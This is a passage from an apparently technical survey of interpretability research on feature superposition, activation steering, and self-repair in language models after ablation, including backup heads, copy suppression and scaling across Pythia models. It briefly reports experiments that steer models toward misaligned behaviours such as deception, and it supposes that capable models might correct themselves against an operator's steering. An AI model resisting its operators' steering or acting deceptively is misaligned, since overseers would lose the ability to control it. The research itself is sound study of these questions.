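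How this affects control depends on whether the aim is to read features or to steer with them. Only features active in the same text interfere with reading. If 100 other features are active with strength 1 and their directions are random, the typical error in reading one feature along its own direction is √(100/d), where d is the model's width. That is 0.22 at a width of 2,048 and 0.11 at 8,192. The wider model loses this advantage if it has 400 other features active at once, since √(400/8,192) is again 0.22. It keeps the advantage if it stores four times as many features but still has only 100 others active at once.

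Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for the worst case, in which linear probes must read every possible combination of k active features to within a fixed error. The required width grows almost as fast as the square of k, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. Going from 10,000 stored features to 100 million would at most roughly double the required width, while doubling the number of active features would roughly quadruple it. So it matters more how many features larger models use at once, which the SAE results don't settle.

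Steering a model along one feature's direction also shifts the readings of all the other stored features, active or not. Shi and colleagues show that with n features in d dimensions, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to at least n/d − 1 on average. This bound is 9 both for 20,480 features in 2,048 dimensions and for 81,920 features in 8,192 dimensions. The wider model spreads the same total over four times as many features, and because the total is a sum of squares, each feature moves about half as far. This helps if later layers filter out small shifts, but makes little difference if they add them all up.

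A toy experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* suggests that spreading interference across more dimensions can make a model more resistant to attack. Small classifiers with different numbers of classes and dimensions were attacked with small changes to their inputs. With three classes per dimension, accuracy under attack was 31% in a two-dimensional model and 59% in a five-dimensional one. With one class per dimension, though, the wider model did slightly worse, and adding classes without adding dimensions consistently reduced accuracy under attack.

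A wider model can also represent features that a smaller model leaves out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that only some features in a toy model receive vectors of appreciable length until the model reaches a critical width. Beyond that width, every feature has one, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports what may be a similar effect in language models, where positive and negative emotions formed separate clusters in the final layer only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions. If an operator wants to steer a concept that a smaller model barely represents, that weak representation could matter more than interference.

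### Models built to be interpretable

The most direct claim that size makes internals clearer comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that by their measures "the model does not become harder to understand as it scales". They studied models built to be interpretable, with labelled concepts in the training data and a special module in the architecture.

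The module sits just before the final matrix and splits the activation into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of vectors for known concepts, from a library of more than 33,000 that Madsen and colleagues extracted from training documents. The vector u is a sum of features that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the final matrix is linear, every logit is an exact sum of contributions from these parts. An operator can steer the model by adding a concept's own vector, without having to estimate one afterwards.

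Madsen and colleagues measured four properties:

- concept loss, the error in detecting which known concepts are present in a passage,
- independence loss, the amount of linear correlation between k and u,
- concept contribution, the share of the logits' absolute size that comes from k and u and not from ε,
- concept alignment, a rating from 1 to 5 by another language model of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its label.

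They trained models with the module across three orders of magnitude of compute, including both ordinary next-word predictors and diffusion models, which fill in masked words. For each metric they fitted a curve of the form m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β), where C is training compute and e is the level the metric approaches as compute grows without limit. All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model. The curves fit loosely, explaining 49 to 75% of the variation among individual models. Curves with separate terms for parameters and training tokens explained 62 to 94%.

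The test was an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues predicted its scores from the smaller models alone.

| Metric | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
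| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the predictions were close. Madsen and colleagues describe the independence loss as better than expected, and it was better than the prediction from compute. But the curve with separate terms fitted the smaller diffusion models better on this metric, and the 8B model did about two and a half times worse than that curve predicted. Its independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, reaching 1.91 by the end, and fell to 1.55 only after another 150 billion tokens of training with a revised penalty. The trend from small models therefore did not predict a problem that appeared in the long 8B training run.

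The trends that did hold also warrant caution. The concept library was the same for all sizes, so larger models had more room for each known concept. If ordinary models use their extra width to store more concepts, they may not improve in the same way. Concept contribution counts the unlabelled features in u as well as the known concepts, so a score of 0.876 doesn't mean people can understand 87.6% of a prediction.

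None of the four metrics measures steering, and steering the 8B model didn't work well at first. At a late stage of pretraining, Madsen and colleagues tested 72 concepts and had a language model rate the concept's presence and the text's quality from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly than a prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts didn't become active in the module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model never having encountered an added vector during training.

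They then added four short phases in which the model practised responding to such vectors. A 10-billion-token run with these phases scored 1.24 for the concept and 1.14 for quality, against 1.21 and 0.99 for the same run without them. So good representations weren't enough for good steering, even in a model with a dedicated vector for every known concept, and training measurably improved steering at a fixed model size.

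### Behaviour, method and training

That result also fits the view that size decides little, as do large differences within a single model. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which has also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, concludes that how well steering works depends heavily on the type of behaviour. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, personas such as a pirate, public figures, and styles such as writing in capital letters. They made each steering vector in the usual way, from layer 15 activations on prompts for and against the behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

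Steering scored higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower on personas (67.1 against 88.7) and lower still on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). On style, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at capital letters.

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has, but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. This is plausible, though their own results complicate it. When they varied the steering strength, personas and style peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both analyses, but the order of the other categories differed between the two.

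The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviours would steer well; its correlation with success across the 50 behaviours was only −0.045. Using more examples did help. For a vegan persona, vectors made from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed. The result of a comparison between a small and a large model could therefore depend on how many examples the researcher used for each.

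Control also depends on how precisely an operator specifies the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the coarse target is to express autonomy, the intermediate one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the fine one is to use the word "self-authored". The benchmark has eight targets at each level in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features.

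They tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored each answer from 0 to 4 on the target, on following the user's instruction and on fluency. Their summary score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. Averaging it over all models and domains gives these results:

| Method | Coarse target | Intermediate target | Fine target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a difference of averages | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
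| Steering with a trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |

Steering matched prompting on coarse targets and came close on intermediate ones, but failed on exact wording. This is probably because a constant vector pushes equally at every token, while a required word needs a strong push at one point and none afterwards. The training method also mattered, with RePS scoring ten times as high as the simple method on fine targets.

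The three models are close in size, yet RePS scored 1.92 on fine targets with Gemma and about 1.0 with each of the others. That gap seems more likely to come from differences in architecture, training data or post-training than from one or two billion extra parameters. This fits Cammarata's finding that architecture alone could greatly change how interpretable an image model's neurons were.

But neither study shows that size is unimportant. Bas and Novak steered only one model and say that larger ones might respond differently. Xu and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Size could have a large effect alongside other factors, and Beaglehole and colleagues did observe better steering in larger models. However, results vary enough between behaviours within a single model that a size comparison based on a handful of them could easily give the wrong answer.

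### Where the three views disagree

The views make different predictions on six factual points.

1. What happens when a researcher removes a component? If most of the recovery comes from rescaling in the final normalisation, and not from later components responding to the loss, the resemblance to living systems is superficial.
2. Do larger models make up more of an equal loss? They should if overlap grows with size. If architecture and training matter more, differences between model families should be larger than any trend within a family.
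3. Does steering get weaker or stronger with size? Cleaner directions should give stronger effects with less collateral damage. The opposing prediction is a narrower usable window, and those who think size decides little expect the answer to change with the behaviour and the method.
4. Do models correct themselves while someone is steering them? A more capable model might notice that its text has gone off course and return to the task, which would make control harder even if its concepts were perfectly separate.
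5. How much can a researcher infer about a circuit from ablations? That depends on how common compensation is, and on whether removing several parts together exposes it.
6. Does monitoring follow the same trend as steering? The geometry of superposition allows them to diverge, because interference in reading depends on the features active at the time, while a steering vector disturbs all the features that overlap with it.

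## What happens inside a model when a component is removed

The self-repair that follows an ablation has several causes. Sometimes another component takes over the removed component's work. But often the components that had been counteracting it reduce their opposing effect, or the final normalisation scales up what remains. The ablation produces the same small drop in every case, so further experiments are needed to tell the causes apart.

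### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first well-studied case came from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The model's score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56.

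The researchers traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that John appears twice, and others use that information to shift attention away from John. Three "name mover" heads near the end of the network then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before were now copying Mary to the output. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these backup name movers and looked at what they did in the intact model:

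- four behaved much like name movers,
- two attended equally to both names and copied both,
- one attended mostly to the first mention of the repeated name and copied it,
- one seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses.

This is close to degeneracy in Whitacre and Bender's strict sense, because the heads have different roles in the intact model but share an ability to copy names. However, the backup heads accounted for only part of the recovery. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name and affect what happens after a removal.

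### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention or MLP layers instead of single heads, replacing each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

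McGrath and colleagues measured the total response by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that had contributed 1 logit would lower the output logit by about 0.3. The compensation was also predictable from the removed layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the two explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. At every layer after the 13th, the compensation was smaller than the loss.

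The source of the compensation changed with the depth of the ablation. After ablations in the earlier layers, other attention layers provided much of the compensation. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less than they had before the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why this distinction matters. One component contributes x, a later component contributes f, and the output is y = x + f. Suppose x is 2 in the intact model and the researcher sets it to 0.

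| | Rule for the later component | Output before removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | f = −x | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Replacement | f = 0 while x is intact, otherwise 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both rows. In the first row, x had no net effect, so there was nothing to restore. In the second, x produced the whole output, and something else took over when x was removed. Only the second case resembles a backup in a living system. The Chinchilla results include partial versions of both cases.

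### Opposition that weakens

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of the negative name movers works. In the paper's example, "All's fair in love and", early layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. The negative head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The paper attributes at least 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text to this mechanism, called copy suppression.

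The same mechanism works against the right answer in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict Mary, a word that has already appeared, so the negative head lowers Mary's logit. If a researcher removes the name movers, the head has much less of a prediction to suppress and lowers Mary's logit less, which offsets part of the drop caused by the removal.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed after the removal, as a share of the total change. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair. When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, and each reversal raises Mary's logit.

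It isn't clear what the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed from the backup heads' input the residual stream direction that raises Mary's logit, most of the heads behaved much as before. Some other part of the name movers' output must suppress the backup heads.

Single neurons can also counteract earlier components. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds 1 to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher removes the first, the second no longer subtracts anything. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, which counts as self-repair of 0.7. But the first component's net contribution to the output was only 0.3, so the model has not made up for any of the loss.

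Rushing and Nanda found such erasure neurons in the last MLP layers of several models. In Llama-7B, that layer has 11,008 neurons, yet after one late head was removed, the most helpful neuron alone restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The most helpful neurons differed between prompts. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects mostly cancelled out.

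### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some of the repair after an ablation happens without any head or neuron changing its output. When an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, the final normalisation divides the stream by a smaller factor, so the contributions of the remaining components grow.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with no heads or neurons downstream of it. Let r be the final residual stream and w the direction that raises the correct token's logit. Leaving out constant terms, the steps are:

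1. In the intact model, logit = w·r / S.
2. The ablation changes the stream by Δr and the factor from S to S′, so the new logit is w·(r + Δr) / S′.
3. With the original factor, the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = w·Δr / S. The new logit is therefore (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE).
4. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the gain from scaling up the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution, also scaled up. Subtracting ΔDE from both sides leaves the self-repair, (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE).

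A small change in S can matter because it multiplies the whole logit. As an invented example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and the change in scale adds back 0.02 × 14.5 = 0.29, so self-repair restores 58% of what the head supplied.

This rescaling does much less to protect the model's answer. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 12, which the head does not affect. Removing the head would cut the correct token's lead from 3 to 2.5, and rescaling would raise it only to 2.55, restoring 10% of the lost lead. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same positive factor, so it can never change which token ranks first.

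The normalisation factor S usually falls after an ablation, probably because components tend to push in similar directions. Removing one shortens the residual stream vector, and a replacement taken from unrelated text is unlikely to point in the same direction as the rest. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in the smallest Pythia model they used, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S fell (S/S′ was above 1) on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a head that helped the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit. Researchers can avoid this artefact by holding S fixed while they ablate.

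Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough figure because the percentages vary so much that they capped each token's value between 0 and 100. Gupta and colleagues also count the final normalisation as one of three sources of repair in Llama 3.1 8B, along with the release of copy suppression and the net response of backups.

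### Redistribution inside an attention head

Compensation can also happen within a single head. A head computes a score for each position in the text, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher suppresses the first score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Suppressing only the second score has no effect either. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

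This also misleads methods that estimate importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change. Let aⱼ be the score at position j, sⱼ its weight, z the output, and gⱼ the rate at which z rises with that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all positions k other than j

In the example, the gradient for the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. The first position supplies half the output but appears irrelevant, because any weight it loses goes to an equally useful position.

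Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on cut-offs they chose, such as how similar two positions' effects had to be. As a stronger test, they suppressed the two largest scores together. In the cases they had identified, this consistently changed the output by more than the sum of the effects of suppressing each score alone.

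Redistribution protects against changes to what a head attends to, including those caused by removing earlier components that affect its attention scores, but not against removal of the head itself. It also depends on the text repeating the same information at several positions, so it is closer to redundancy in the data than to a backup component.

### Repair across models and ordinary text

Most early evidence came from narrow sets of prompts, so Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed general text. They used a million tokens for Pythia and GPT-2, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, since most heads contribute little to most predictions.

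Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, including heads in the last layer, where only the normalisation can compensate for the removal. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the correct token's logit.

Self-repair was also very noisy. For the same head in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the network restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the head had contributed on others. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relationship to the damage from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism or simple rule was unlikely to explain self-repair. Their results concern only direct effects on the next token, so they don't show whether models also restore the information that a head supplies to later components.

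### Repair as a proportional response

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that most apparent compensation follows one rule and that the components involved are already responding before the removal. Deleting a component can't settle the question, because it tests only one level of damage. At that level, a component that switches on when a signal disappears can give the same result as one that responds in proportion to the signal.

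They therefore varied the damage in steps. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons carry more than half of the signal for the answer. A dose of λ = +1 leaves that signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. At each dose, they measured how much a later unit, such as a neuron, contributed to the right answer's lead. To do this, they replaced the unit's activation with the one it has on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and recorded how far the lead fell.

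Between λ = −1 and +1, the contributions followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. They tested 81 units in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted results at two doses in between, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

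For example, one neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −1.42 on true statements in the intact model (λ = 1) and +0.47 at λ = −1. A line through these two points has slope γ ≈ −0.95 and intercept own ≈ −0.48. With the signal removed (λ = 0), the neuron would therefore still oppose the right answer, but only about a third as strongly. It supports the right answer only when the signal points well towards the wrong one, because opposing the signal then favours the right answer. Its contribution changes sign without anything switching on.

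The formula can also describe backup heads. Take two units with γ = −1, one with own = 0 and the other with own = 1 (again, invented numbers). The first contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 once the signal is removed, like a head that suppresses copying. The second contributes 0 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is removed, so it looks like a backup that had been dormant. Both respond to the signal in the same proportion. "Release of opposition" is slightly misleading for the second unit, because the earlier signal was suppressing the unit's output and the unit wasn't opposing the answer. This fits the finding that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it.

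Ahmad and colleagues also tested the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Uneven doses may partly explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. The dose in a resample ablation depends on the replacement text, so the same head can receive a weak dose on one token and a strong one on the next. But the main experiments testing the law used only one task and one answer token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights could be quite different among other units.

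*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that layers routinely oppose each other in ordinary runs, when no component has been removed. It compared what each layer adds to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, while layers further apart showed no such opposition. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine below −0.1.

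Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size, and the next layer's opposition to it grew almost linearly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added to the stream in the direction of the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that this effect may come from some other kind of self-repair.

### The disagreement about normalisation

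Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the final normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response they measured. The earlier estimate of around 30% measures something different, so the two figures need not conflict.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Replace a signal with the one for the opposite answer, or a stronger version of it |
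| What the rescaling multiplies | The correct token's whole logit | One later unit's contribution to the answer's lead |
| What they compare it with | The removed head's direct effect | The change in that unit's contribution |
| Result | Around 30% | At most 4.5% |

The type of intervention matters because deleting a component tends to shorten the residual stream vector, while swapping in the opposite signal doesn't necessarily do so. At high doses, the swap often lengthened the vector. Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to deletions.

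The result also depends on which output is measured. In the earlier example with logits of 15 and 12, the same rescaling reversed 58% of the drop in the correct token's logit but only 10% of the drop in its lead over the other token. A 2% change in a single unit's contribution is tiny, because that contribution is usually much smaller than the whole logit.

Both results can therefore be right. Rescaling can account for a sizeable part of the repair seen after a deletion while barely changing how later units respond. Several of the counterweights also went from a negative contribution to a positive one, which rescaling can't cause. The usual way of measuring repair exaggerates the resemblance to living systems, but normalisation doesn't explain all of it.

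### What this could mean for steering

Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor Patrawala and colleagues tested how later layers respond to ordinary steering vectors, so what follows is an inference. If later layers cancel a fixed fraction c of a steering vector of strength α, the remaining strength is (1 − c)α, and an operator can restore the full effect by using α/(1 − c) instead. If later layers cancel 60%, for instance, the operator needs two and a half times the original strength.

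The response would be harder to deal with if later layers started correcting only once a push crossed some threshold, and then held the output at its normal value. A stronger push would then have no effect until the correction reached its limit, when the behaviour might change abruptly. Tests with small pushes would also be a poor guide to the effects of larger ones.

The evidence favours the proportional version, but only over a limited range. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed a signal but did not strengthen it. Patrawala and colleagues did strengthen a layer's contribution, and beyond twice its normal size, the opposing response began to offset a smaller share of the increase. They suggest that this could explain why steering with SAE latents has sometimes needed up to ten times a latent's highest normal value. At such strengths, a larger share of the steering effect may remain.

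However, if later layers cancel the intended effect but not the side effects, increasing the dose two and a half times also increases the side effects about two and a half times. The usable steering window would then shrink, even though the operator could still reach the target behaviour.

Some directions may also be much harder to steer than others. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a layer responds to small changes along the directions that the previous layer had written most strongly. The responses clustered near −1, where the layer cancels the whole change, and near +0.5, where it adds half as much again. Where the layer cancels the change, a larger change wouldn't help as long as the response stays proportional. They propose looking for directions that the next layer doesn't correct and steering along those.

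### Why models repair themselves

Models often survive an ablation, which is puzzling because ordinary training doesn't reward them for it. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which does reward it. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without any and still showed the Hydra effect. The two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition between neighbouring layers, GPT-2 and Phi, are in fact the ones whose designs include dropout. Dropout could still affect how much repair a model develops. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which had no dropout, than in GPT-2, but the two also differ in how they represent tokens at the input and output.

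McGrath and colleagues conjectured that weight updates during training might occasionally break a component, and that training might favour networks with backups because the break would harm them less. There is still no direct evidence for this. Supporting it would require showing that updates break components often enough to matter.

Another idea is that models learn to cope with the typos and missing words in real documents, and that this might also help them work around a missing signal inside the network. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, then deleted or replaced some of the numbers. The models could often still predict the right continuation, so they hadn't needed corrupted examples to learn this. A model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the positions were corrupted, but after fine-tuning on moderately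 corrupted sequences, 90% had to be corrupted to cause the same drop. Garg and Beck treat this as a separate problem from recovery after an ablation, and they didn't test whether the fine-tuned model also coped better with losing a component.

A simpler explanation for the part of repair that comes from weaker opposition is that heads that suppress copying may be useful in the intact model, which would make repair a by-product. Training heavily penalises a language model for being confidently wrong, and McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small was overconfident overall. Removing the direct effect of the negative head they studied would make the model underconfident. They warn that better calibration might be incidental and that the head may have formed to stop early layers from copying words too readily. Either way, the head would improve ordinary predictions, so training could favour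 it without favouring robustness to ablation.

That doesn't explain backup heads, which contribute little to the task until another component is removed. Rushing and Nanda propose that they result from iterative inference, in which each layer corrects the errors that remain in the stream's current estimate of the answer. In their account, several heads might be able to copy a name, but normally the earliest one copies it and leaves a signal that this has been done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is absent, so a later head copies the name instead.

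Some of their experiments support this. When they fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names. When they added a head's own output to its input, some heads contributed less, as one would expect if that output signals that the work is complete, but others contributed more. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models don't repair the loss of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in a text. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) later reported evidence that they do. Growth in a head's importance after an ablation predicted repair in 11 of 12 tests, which covered induction heads and three other kinds.

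## Whether larger models repair more of the damage

If the argument from biology is right, a larger model should restore a larger share of the same loss. In the most careful test so far, Gupta and colleagues removed the same contribution from each of six Pythia models and found the opposite. The smallest model restored all of it, and the largest restored about a quarter. Other experiments suggest that larger models often lose less when researchers remove whole layers. Both results can be true, because a model can have more redundant components without having components that compensate for damage.

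### An exact account of a loss

Gupta and colleagues used the sentences about Mary and John, with the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name as the score. They identified retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit as the name movers do in GPT-2 small, and set the outputs of the strongest ones to zero. They then measured five quantities:

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the removed heads no longer make,
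- R, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract from the score,
- B, the backup response, is the net change in what all other heads and MLP layers contribute,
- N is the effect of the final normalisation,
- H, the harm, is the actual fall in the score.

These fit together as

H = D − R − B − N

The equation holds for any model because every component belongs to exactly one of three groups (removed heads, copy-suppression heads and everything else) and N is whatever the groups leave unexplained. It therefore makes no prediction, and the interesting part is how large each term is.

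Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, lowered the score by 0.97 logits less than those heads had contributed. Of this repair, 0.32 logits came from release, 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalisation. The copy-suppression heads had subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they had already released about three quarters of what they could. When twenty or more heads were removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. Beyond about 140, normalisation made the harm slightly worse.

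### Equal damage in six models

Gupta and colleagues found that, at a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, so its score ended slightly higher than before the damage. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12 logits, leaving a loss of about 0.38. Before the damage, all six models scored roughly 4 to 5 logits and almost always preferred the right name, so the larger models weren't simply worse at the task.

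Much of the contrast between the smallest and largest models comes from copy suppression. Suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits (25% of the score) in the intact 410M model, but 0.2 logits (5%) in the 12B model, so a reduction in suppression can offset much more of the damage in the small model.

Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models overshoot. They applied the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the other name rose above its final value and then fell, while at 6.9 and 12 billion parameters it peaked at the last layer. On this account, small models must later suppress an exaggerated answer, while large ones form the answer more directly. Overshoot and suppression also developed broadly together during training, which is consistent with this explanation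 but doesn't establish it. The overshoot disappears if the score compares the right name with the average of all other tokens, so it may be limited to the competition between the two names.

A second experiment used a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The researchers chose the heads and the strength of the damage on one set of prompts, then measured the effects on 2,000 new ones. The last column below is calculated from D and H.

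| Pythia model | D | R | B, from heads | B, from MLP layers | N | H | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
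| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

At 410M, the response of other heads offset about 80% of the deficit that remained after release. At 12B it offset about 9%.

Repair in the table looks more like a step than a steady decline. The three smaller models repair everything, repair drops by more than half between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and it barely changes from 6.9 to 12 billion. Weaker suppression can't explain the step, because release contributed almost nothing at 1 and 1.4 billion parameters either. Other heads compensated for the whole loss in those two models, and their response nearly vanishes at 2.8 billion. Repair fell even though the 2.8B model has more layers available to respond, with 32 compared to 24 in the 1.4B model.

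Each size has only one training run, so the step could be a peculiarity of these models. The results also give no particular reason to expect repair to reach zero in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Blocking the response

A model can have backups even if its net response is small. To test this, Gupta and colleagues picked the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of the helpful response and held those heads at their normal output while the rest of the network ran. The set had one head at 1B and 34 at 12B.

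At 12B, blocking these heads added about 0.30 logits of harm, although the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. At 2.8B, it added 0.84, where the net response had been 0.09. The larger models therefore have heads that respond usefully. The total may be small because other heads change in the opposite direction and cancel most of the benefit, but nobody has tested this.

The 1B model showed the opposite pattern. Its other heads had supplied 1.11 logits of repair, but blocking the main backup head added only 0.10 logits of harm. When the researchers also blocked the copy-suppression heads, the harm rose to 0.82 logits, about the size of the full deficit. Presumably the copy-suppression heads had suppressed the name less once the backup head stopped copying it, so one form of repair had compensated for the loss of the other.

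In the three largest models, blocking both kinds of response raised the harm above the deficit. In the 2.8B model, the harm was 1.77 logits and the deficit was 0.89. Something else in the network must have been making the loss worse. A likely cause is that later components work less well without the retrieval heads' output, an effect that Rushing and Nanda described. If so, larger models may have both more backups and more components that depend on the damaged part.

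This partly resembles networked buffering, where many parts each make a small adjustment. But the distributed response made larger systems more robust in Whitacre and Bender's simulation, while here it leaves most of the damage unrepaired.

### Other models and other kinds of damage

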